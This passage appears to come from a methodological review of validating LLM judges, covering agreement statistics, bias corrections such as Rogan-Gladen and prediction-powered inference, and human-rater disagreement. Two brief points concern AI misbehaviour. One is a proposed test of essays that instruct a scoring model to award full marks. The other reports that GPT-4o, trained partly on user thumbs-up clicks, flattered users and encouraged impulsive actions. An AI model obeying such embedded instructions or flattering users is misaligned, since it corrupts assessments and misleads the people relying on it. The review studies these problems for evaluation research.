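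In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 would have averaged 0.470 if Claude's errors had been independent of each other, but they clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it to 0.522. So the alpha values in Feuer and colleagues' results don't show whether a judge is accurate.

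Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts as well, and reporting both kinds of error. Claude credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked, but missed only 0.1% of the items they contained. These error rates are much more useful to someone setting a pass mark than a reliability of 0.52. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but the argument about what the formulas contain doesn't depend on either.

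### A judge that counted reported errors

A judge can also follow its instructions exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026) found this in his own research on teams of AI agents, described in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

Rodrigues tested whether sharing messages spreads false beliefs among agents, so the construct was how often agents assert something false. In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor planned a holiday. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and told it to repeat this in every update. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent saw everything its teammates wrote.

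The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received six true facts about the trip and one agent's output, and listed every fact that the output contradicted. Under its instructions, any incompatible statement counted. A planner that wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona would have caught the error, but the judge would still flag the sentence because it contains the wrong city. By this measure, sharing messages raised the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first interpreted the increase as contamination.

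For the re-score, three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, they decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, asserted the correct value or did not mention the fact. Rodrigues had fixed the analysis plan before the first call. A judge that flags any wrong value counts assertions and attributions together, so the change it finds is the sum of two changes. On the new labels, these were:

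change in mentions (+0.1996) = change in assertions (−0.0208) + change in attributions (+0.2204)

The 95% interval for assertions included zero (−0.0458 to +0.0041), so there was no clear change. Of 50 outputs in which the Claude-based planner or advisor had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and one gave only the correct city.

The error favored methods of communication that show agents less of each other's work. Agents can report a teammate's mistake only if they see it, so a method that shows them more will get a higher (worse) score even if nobody is misled. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts (the city and the airport). If all their outputs reported the wrong destination and none believed it, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. The actual rise from their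 reports on those two facts was 0.204.

Checking the judge's agreement with people might well have missed this, because people told to flag any incompatible statement would probably have flagged the same sentences. The three new judges also flagged them, matching the original judge with a kappa of 0.708 when Rodrigues counted mentions.

It is less certain whether sharing messages ever spreads false beliefs. The main result comes from only ten trials with shared messages. LLM judges labeled the outputs, and human labels for 120 of them are still pending. With agents based on Meta's Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong city. In 40 new trials per condition in November 2026, scored by two Claude models, assertions fell by 0.0505 if both judges had to agree and rose by 0.0161 if either was enough. Mentions rose under both rules.

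### Splitting a construct into parts

Rodrigues fixed the score by replacing one question with a more precise set of labels. Pita proposes a general procedure for doing this, called grain calibration, for constructs based on a theory. The main example is "care", one of the basic moral concerns in moral foundations theory. A model that relies on words about harm will often label a text as care when the text is only negative.

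The researcher first splits the construct into the components that the theory requires, and turns each into a yes-or-no question that a model can answer reliably from the text. For care, the questions are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a living being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on the suffering. The model must quote the words that support each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers. Here is how it would work on three invented sentences if the rule required all three:

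| Text | Suffering? | Welfare at stake? | Stance? | Care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is shameful that the home let its residents go hungry." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Two passengers broke their legs in the crash." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Sitting through that film was agony, and I want an apology." | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Pita would fit the rule to human labels with logistic regression, which gives each question a weight that the researcher compares with the theory. If the question about stance has almost no weight, the score depends mostly on vocabulary, even if it agrees well with people. Two questions that always get the same answer may not be separate components. A large gap between the combined score and the model's ordinary one-step label suggests that the label depends on something outside the theory. The researcher then rewrites the questions and repeats the process.

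Scoring a text through small questions shows how the judge gets from text to score, which an agreement figure can't do. This corresponds to what Messick called the substantive aspect of validity, which is evidence that the process behind a score is the one the theory describes. But the model could still answer each question by a shortcut, and a quotation shows where it found support but not why it answered yes. The method also still relies on agreement with people, since human labels determine the weights. And if the researcher keeps revising until the weights fit the theory, the fit proves little unless it holds on new texts.

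Pita's paper has no original data and leaves the full demonstration to a later paper. Pita also accepts that a mistaken theory would produce a faithful measure of the wrong construct. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) applies the method to the Portuguese model AMALIA. It adds that such evidence doesn't show that scores predict anything, that they generalize to other groups and writing styles, or that the construct is valid in Portuguese.

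### Human raters and correlates

One reply is that people take shortcuts too, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives good evidence for this. One group of crowd-workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The crowd-workers also confused criteria. When a text answered a different question from the one shown, they marked it as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the question.

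In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The crowd-workers tended to miss factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. So the judge that passes every confident answer has an exaggerated form of a bias found in real raters.

Trained raters are a fairer comparison for a judge that scores essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay spreads to its scores on separate criteria. A first comparison, in which judges and people scored different essays, suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as people. When both scored the same two sets of essays, judges showed less. On the first set, the median judge's halo, measured as a leftover correlation between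 criteria, was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open because the figures depend heavily on the statistical model. On another set of essays, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. Repeating the same call made scores more consistent but not more accurate.

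The reply is therefore a good answer to the view that only machines confuse criteria, but it gives much less support to the claim that agreement is enough. If tone sways raters, it probably also sways a judge that matches them closely, and the closer the match, the stronger that effect is likely to be.

Some unknown correlate could always explain a judge's agreement with people, and no amount of further agreement could rule out every one. The objection from shortcuts is stronger when it names a correlate, such as tone, because researchers can then test it. They can find answers that are confident but wrong, or hesitant but correct, or create them by editing. If the judge still agrees with careful fact-checkers on these answers, it is not scoring tone.

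## The view that validity must be shown for each use

On this view, evidence of validity supports only a particular reading of an LLM judge's scores for a particular purpose, and a new purpose needs its own evidence. A judge's errors depend on what it is scoring, so it may check facts well in news articles but badly in medical notes. How much those errors matter depends on the decision, so a judge that is good enough to rank two chatbots may be too lenient to decide which students pass an exam.

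### Kane's chain of inferences

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) treats each interpretation of a score as an argument from the score to a statement or a decision. Kane's example is an algebra test that places college students in calculus or a remedial course. Using the test this way assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes things that people seldom state, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing skills. If it doesn't, the college is wrong to send students there, even if every score is correct.

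Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four kinds of inference: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a college sets ten short written questions on cell biology. An LLM judge passes or fails each answer, and students with fewer than six passes take a remedial course. For a student with six passes, the argument runs like this:

| Inference | What the college concludes | What it assumes |
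|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The student gave six correct answers | The judge applies the rubric as a biology teacher would, even to answers in clumsy English |
| Generalization | The student would get about six on similar questions another day | Ten questions are enough, and the judge's verdicts won't change next month |
| Extrapolation | The student knows enough biology to follow the main course | Short written answers reflect the knowledge that the course requires |
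| Decision | The student can skip the remedial course | Six is the right pass mark, and the remedial course helps students who score lower |

A judge's agreement with teachers is mainly evidence for the scoring step, but the college may be able to reuse earlier evidence for the other steps. If it has shown that teachers' marks on this test predict success in the main course, that evidence also applies to a judge that closely matches the teachers, provided the judge's errors don't fall mostly on one group of students.

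Kane advises researchers to test the most doubtful assumption first. Without a stated argument, they tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, and Kane warns that such evidence can look good while leaving the main question unanswered. For an LLM judge, the easiest evidence to get is usually its agreement with people on an existing benchmark. But the college's most doubtful assumption may be that the judge is fair to students writing in a second language, which a benchmark of chatbot answers can't test.

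Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" covers both support for what a score means and support for using it, which he considers incompatible concerns. The biology scores could measure knowledge accurately even if the remedial course were a waste of time, and it would be odd to treat the course's failure as a fault in the judge. This is a fair objection to including the decision step under validity. It doesn't show that a judge can be valid in general, because the scoring step can also fail when the subject or the writers change, and then the score no longer means the same thing.

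### Evidence for high-stakes scoring

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) set out what evidence a testing company should collect before using a language model to score exams. They work at ETS, which makes the TOEFL and GRE tests. ETS already scores essays with e-rater, a program that measures features such as grammar and organization and combines them to predict human ratings. A prompted model has no such built-in link to human ratings, so Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence. They want records of how developers chose the model and prompt, repeated scoring of the same essays over time, and expert review of the model's explanations. They also want tests with essays that just tell the model to award full marks.

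They tried this on GPT-4, with essays from three tests. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappas with human ratings.

| | GPT-4 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE (graduate-school applicants) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (future teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On both the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was one point above the human score for essays that people scored 1, 2 or 3 out of 6, and one point below it for essays that people scored 6. These scores could be good enough for someone who only wants to separate very good essays from very bad ones. But if the pass mark were 4, GPT-4 would pass at least half of the essays that people scored 3.

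GPT-4 did better in a smaller comparison of 123 TOEFL essays with two human ratings, where its scores correlated 0.79 with the second rater's, compared with 0.70 between the two human raters. Casabianca and colleagues were still not ready to replace a rater, because the figure doesn't show that GPT-4 agreed for appropriate reasons. Experts had found its stated reasons accurate for only 65% of the responses they reviewed. The team also had no evidence on whether scores stayed the same over time, whether they were fair to different language groups, or how they related to the multiple-choice sections. They concluded that GPT-4's scores should not be reported unless combined with e-rater's or with human ratings. A model from late 2026 would probably agree with people much more closely, but ETS would still need the missing evidence.

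Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, make a similar argument about search engines and the chatbots built on them. In early rounds of a research competition on web search, several teams concluded that the links between pages did not help rank them. Links are extremely helpful, but the competition's tasks didn't resemble the way people use the web. The scores may have been valid for those tasks, but it was a mistake to extrapolate from them to everyday web search.

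Most of the team works at Microsoft, where they check an evaluation method differently depending on its use. To compare two versions of a product, they check how often the method prefers the better of two results, and to find faults, they check how often it is right about a single result. They recommend documenting the conditions under which a method has been validated, including the topics, types of question, formats and users. Human labels can also become outdated as products change. If the labelled sample leaves out some real use, evaluators can't test whether the scores are valid for it.

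### Correcting the judge with local human ratings

Under this view, evaluators should collect a sample of human ratings for each use. They can use the sample to report how often the judge agrees with the human ratings and to correct the judge's pass rate.

Suppose teachers would pass 600 of 1,000 biology answers, a true rate of 0.60. The judge's sensitivity is the share of these good answers that it passes, here 0.90. Its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 0.80. It therefore passes 540 of the 600 good answers and 80 of the 400 bad ones, or 620 in all. In general,

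observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The college sees only the 0.62, so it estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that both the teachers and the judge have marked. It then calculates the corrected rate as (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

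The formula corrects only the total. The judge still failed 60 good answers and passed 80 bad ones, and the calculation doesn't identify them. A college can use the corrected figure to publish its pass rate, but not to place individual students.

Suppose the college uses the same judge for chemistry. The true rate is still 0.60 and sensitivity is still 0.90, but the judge is weaker in chemistry and its specificity is only 0.50. It passes 540 good answers and 200 bad ones, an observed rate of 0.74. If the college applies the error rates from biology, it gets (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.77, so the correction raises the overestimate from 14 points to 17. With the specificity for chemistry, the formula gives 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60, the true rate.

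*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
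| Formula, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The formula made an already wrong result worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so the result would have looked conclusive. The subject was the same for both models, but the judges were much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 is no better than guessing. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Changing who wrote the answers can therefore matter as much as changing the subject. PPI++, which the next part explains, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

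Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model compared. If these rates are poor or differ widely between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the best result. Even in mathematics, where the error rates looked similar for both models, applying the same correction to both turned a practically equal pair into a clear win for Qwen.

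Researchers sometimes have to apply a judge's error rates to cases unlike those on which they were measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. None of those pairs consisted of two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested". Very small samples cause a different problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

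*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets error rates differ between kinds of output. This could help when a task mixes easy and hard subjects, but users of the method still need to know roughly how large the errors are for each kind.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. It measures the average gap between human and judge on a small sample and applies it to everything the judge has scored:

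estimated rate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

In the chemistry example, the judge passes 74% of all answers. The teachers then mark 200 answers chosen at random and pass 118 of them, while the judge passes 146. The average gap is (118 − 146) / 200, or −0.14, so the estimated pass rate is 0.74 − 0.14 = 0.60. The teachers' marks alone would have given 0.59. The judge passed 73% of the sample, slightly below its overall rate, which suggests that the sample was slightly weaker than the full set of answers. The estimate corrects for this. The method also works for scores on a scale.

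PPI++, a refinement of PPI, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen from the data. If the judge's scores are only weakly related to the human labels, the weight moves towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

Both versions need labels from the answers under study. Suppose the college reuses its average gap of −0.02 from biology for a weaker year, in which only 30% of biology answers deserve to pass. With unchanged error rates, the judge passes 41%, and prediction-powered inference gives 39%. The error-rate formula gives 0.21 / 0.70, or 30%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But as the chemistry example showed, the formula fails when the error rates change, and the college needs new labels to tell which kind of change has happened. With a random sample of new labels, prediction-powered inference works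 in either case.

The sample has to be random, or the method has to account for how evaluators chose it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses rankings where earlier votes determine which models people compare next, a case that most such methods don't cover.

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the biology teachers reward confident phrasing, the corrected pass rate will reproduce that preference more precisely than the raw rate did. The corrected rate also reflects only those teachers' standards, since a judge that passes validation against one panel can fail against another.

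Thomas and colleagues give an example in which even the best human labels were not enough. They reserve "gold" for labels from people with a real need and knowledge of the topic, and the thumbs-up clicks of ChatGPT users met that standard. OpenAI used such clicks, among other signals, to train and evaluate GPT-4o, and the resulting chatbot flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. A perfect correction would have recovered the true rate of thumbs-up clicks, but OpenAI also wanted a chatbot that was good for its users, which the clicks didn't measure.

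### Does validation cost more than the judge saves?

If every use needs its own human ratings, LLM judges may lose their advantage in speed and cost. Casabianca and colleagues concede that expert reviews and the other studies they ask for could make an off-the-shelf model less cost-effective than people hope.

Lee and colleagues tested part of this objection by asking whether a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise result when used to correct a judge's scores or when simply averaged. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, averaging was more precise than correcting any of the seven judges they tried, although correcting Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, correction was more precise even with the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

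Their estimate of how many labels are needed should also be read with caution. They calculate that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1 for a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 that passes 30% of answers. In that case the corrected rate is zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero, which narrows it. If the same judge passed 50% of answers, their formula would give a width of about 0.21 from 200 labels.

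The choice of correction makes a large difference. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the saving by effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally precise result without a judge. The table applies this measure to the college's two subjects, assuming that teachers mark 200 randomly chosen answers in each and the judge marks a very large number.

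| Effective sample size of 200 labels | Biology (specificity 0.80) | Chemistry (specificity 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate formula | 199 | 50 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 344 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 399 | 250 |

In biology, the judge can cut the college's labelling by about half. In chemistry, it saves little labelling even with the best method, and with the error-rate formula the college would do far better to ignore the judge.

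Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, suggest a simpler way to use a judge. Evaluators sort the answers into groups by the judge's score, have people label the same share of each group, and average the human labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores only help balance the sample, so errors in them can't bias the result. In the main tests, on three sets of human preferences and a set of answers with citations, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Some more elaborate methods estimated each system's quality more accurately but were no better at picking the best system, so the right procedure depends on the use.

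These comparisons concern averages, for which a few hundred human labels are often enough anyway. A school that needs a mark for each of 100,000 essays can't get them from a sample. Using a judge there saves far more work than a validation study takes. But correction can't fix individual marks, so the judge has to be accurate on each essay.

Not every use needs as much evidence as an ETS exam. A student may lose a term to a wrong placement, but a developer who picks the worse of two prompt drafts can undo the choice the next day. Thomas and colleagues accept that a cheaper method with acceptable validity may be more useful than an ideal one that is too expensive to run.

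A harder problem for this view is deciding when a use counts as new. Every batch of answers differs somewhat from the last, and nobody can revalidate a judge for each one. The college could reasonably collect fresh labels whenever the subject, the students, the rubric or the judge model changes, and it would not need many to detect a large fall in accuracy. With 50 answers that teachers had failed, the margin of error for specificity would be about 11 percentage points at 0.80 and 14 at 0.50, small enough to distinguish a specificity of 0.80 from one of 0.50. Teachers fail 40% of the answers, so the college would need about 125 marked answers to get 50 failed ones.

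## What does agreement show when human raters disagree?

For SummEval, the benchmark of machine-written news summaries, 16 systems each summarized the same 100 articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) also had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rate them. The table shows Pearson correlations, using each panel's average score.

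| | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge would seem fairly good to someone who had only the experts' scores, but useless to someone who had only the crowdworkers' scores.

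Noise in the crowdworkers' scores can't explain the difference, because one crowdworker's scores predict another's well. For coherence, Narayanan estimates the reliability of their average score at 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79. This reliability limits the judge's correlation with the average to √0.83, or 0.91. The standard correction divides the judge's correlation by this limit, which raises it only from 0.030 to 0.033.

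A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan tested six models from the same family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, though the 3-billion model did worse than the 1.5-billion one. Correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 for all six. The experts' scores predict the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's do.

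### What each panel responded to

Narayanan then asked how much of the variation in scores depends on which system wrote a summary, and how much on which article it summarizes. The measure, eta squared, is the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them. If every system's summaries received the same average score, the share for systems would be zero.

| | Share explained by system | Share explained by article |
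|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The benchmark is meant to compare systems, but the crowdworkers' scores don't distinguish between the 16 systems at all. A reliability of 0.83 doesn't show this problem.

The article explains at most 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, although Narayanan describes them as varying mainly by article. If the reliability estimate is right, about two-thirds of the variation in their average reflects something else that the crowdworkers agreed on and that the experts' and the judge's scores do not reflect. Summary length doesn't explain it, since its correlation with the crowdworkers' scores is below 0.09. The data set may instead attach some ratings to the wrong summaries. Narayanan checked the data by recalculating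 Krippendorff's alpha, but alpha would be the same if whole sets of ratings were swapped between summaries. Any such mix-up would probably date from the original release, because *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) already reported a correlation near zero between the panels.

The crowdworkers rated once, alone, while the experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. The experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The experts may have corrected oversights in the second round, or some may have given way to others.

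Examples from Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the experts noticed real faults. One summary says that a guard's fall "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 out of 5 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. Another contains the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, and the crowdworkers gave it 2.8. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate common problems, so they can't settle which panel was better overall. The crowdworkers were screened native speakers who earned 12 dollars an hour on average. Narayanan warns against blaming them for the difference, because it could just as easily come from the procedure.

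### Why a pooled label favors the judge

Most studies pool a panel's ratings, usually by taking the average or median, and measure how closely the judge agrees with the result. They then compare this with the agreement between individual raters. The comparison is unfair to the human raters, because pooling removes some of the noise from the rating the judge is compared with, while each person is compared with another person's individual rating.

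Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all raters share and an independent error:

score = shared part + error

Suppose the part of the scores that all raters share has a variance of 1, and so does each person's error. Two people's scores then correlate at 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.50. Averaging three people's scores cuts the error variance to 1/3. A judge with an error variance of 2 correlates with that average at 1/(√3 × √1.33), which is also 0.50, so it looks as good as a person even though its error variance is twice as large.

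A matched human baseline corrects the misleading comparison. The researcher sets one person aside and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two people. The person scores 1/(√2 × √1.5), or 0.58, and the judge scores 1/(√3 × √1.5), or 0.47.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this idea to three software tasks that earlier studies had used to test judges. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of code. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, for how well they say what changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each task, He and colleagues used the judge that the original study had found best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the first, GPT-4 for the second and Mistral Large for the third.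 The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and the pooled label is the median.

| | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest | Judge with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java descriptions, adequacy of content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Python descriptions, adequacy of content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
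| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge scores above the first column and below the held-out person in the second. Both gaps below the held-out person are small enough to be chance, but the judge was below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, which also cover conciseness and fluency. If anything, the method still slightly favors the judge, because the judge's target includes one more person's ratings.

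This result is a bigger problem for the way many studies report agreement than for the best version of the argument for replacing human annotators with LLM judges. Calderon and colleagues' test already compares the judge and the excluded annotator with the same remaining annotators.

### Items that people dispute

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between items. On half of the commit messages, the six ratings for "why" differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. For these messages, alpha was 0.40 among the human raters and 0.63 between GPT-4 and the pooled label. GPT-4's higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean that it rates these messages more accurately than people do.

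The matched baseline is 0.57, so most of that lead comes from the pooled label. Some of the rest comes from how the researchers chose the items. Suppose a message enters the disputed group because three people rated it 0, 2 and 4. Two of those ratings are far from the middle. A fourth person's rating, which played no part in the choice, will probably be closer to the middle, and so will a judge's.

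He and colleagues used two controls for this. They let three of the six raters decide which messages were disputed and measured agreement with the other three, repeating this for all 20 ways of dividing the panel. GPT-4's average lead over the matched baseline fell to 0.03. When compared with individual people on the original disputed messages, GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07. It may have done slightly better than a typical rater on those messages, but that comparison doesn't correct for how they were chosen.

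The code descriptions had only three raters each, so the second control put one of them in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to decide which descriptions counted as disputed. In the original analysis, GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 on disputed descriptions in both languages. In the control, the person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same descriptions. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgement, because an ordinary rater also gets a lead just by being left out of the selection.

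### Newer judges on the same tasks

He et al. repeated the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and with two methods that combine several AI agents. Each of the five agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. On a commit message's account of what changed, the three single models scored 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41. On its account of why, they scored 0.60 to 0.64, well below GPT-4's 0.75. For the conciseness of Java descriptions, GPT-5.5 had an alpha of −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo.

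It would be surprising if the newer models understood code less well than GPT-4, and the shortfall has two other possible explanations. The newer models used prompts that the original studies had chosen because they worked well with the old models on these same data. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently stricter than people, even if it ranks the answers in the same order. Calibrating the judges on a few human ratings might therefore remove some of the shortfall, but He and colleagues did not try this.

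To rank judges by one number, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, it uses the average distance between two people's ratings, between the judge's rating and people's, and between a random rating and people's. The weight of an item is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if that is negative. Then

HCA = sum of weight × (random distance − judge distance) / sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

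A judge that scores at random gets about 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. Their worked example has three items on a scale from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common:

| Human ratings | Random distance | Human distance | Weight | Judge's rating | Judge distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
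| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | 0 | any | any |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The third item drops out because its raters agree less than they would by chance. Dropping such items makes the ranking steadier, but a good HCA then doesn't measure how the judge does on disputed items. On readability, human ratings were so close to random that even Gemma 7B, a small Google model, reached 0.79 and several judges exceeded 1. He et al. rightly decline to rank judges on that benchmark.

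### Do judges agree with each other for the right reason?

When human ratings are scarce or contradictory, a developer may use several LLM judges instead and trust the scores they agree on. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that trust is justified. Its main data are 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer.

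They report average Pearson correlations between individual raters for pairs of judges, pairs of people, and pairs of one judge and one person. They treat task quality as the checkable rubric because it concerns whether an answer meets stated requirements.

| | Judge–judge | Judge–person | Person–person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
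| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agree with each other almost exactly as much as people agree with each other, but they agree much less with people. An evaluator who checked only the agreement among judges would see a normal level and no sign of a problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues also express each comparison as an angle. Take three answers that a judge scores 1, 2 and 3 and a person scores 1, 3 and 2. Subtracting each rater's average gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), which are arrows in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between them is the Pearson correlation, here 0.5, so the angle is 60°. Perfect correlation gives 0° and no correlation gives 90°. (They ignore the sign of the correlation.)

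To make the comparison fair, they set one human rater aside and measured the angle from that rater, and from each LLM judge, to the average of the other two raters.

| | Average judge | Held-out person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 11.0° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 9.3° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 4.3° |

For a single rubric, the angle contains the same information as the correlation, so dividing the cosines again gives 58%, 66% and 88%. The benefit comes from matching the judge–person comparison to the person–person one. Comparing judges with the average of all three people instead raised the correlation for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, which would have put the judges above the person–person figure of 0.474.

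The three agreement figures can also answer the question in the heading more directly. Feuer and colleagues' ratio for telling two criteria apart works equally well for two groups of raters:

ratio = judge–person / √(judge–judge × person–person)

This measure estimates how closely the consensus among LLM judges matches the consensus among people, and would be 1 if both groups agreed for the same reason. It is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. So the judges' consensus partly reflects human standards on all three rubrics, but on the first two much of it reflects something else.

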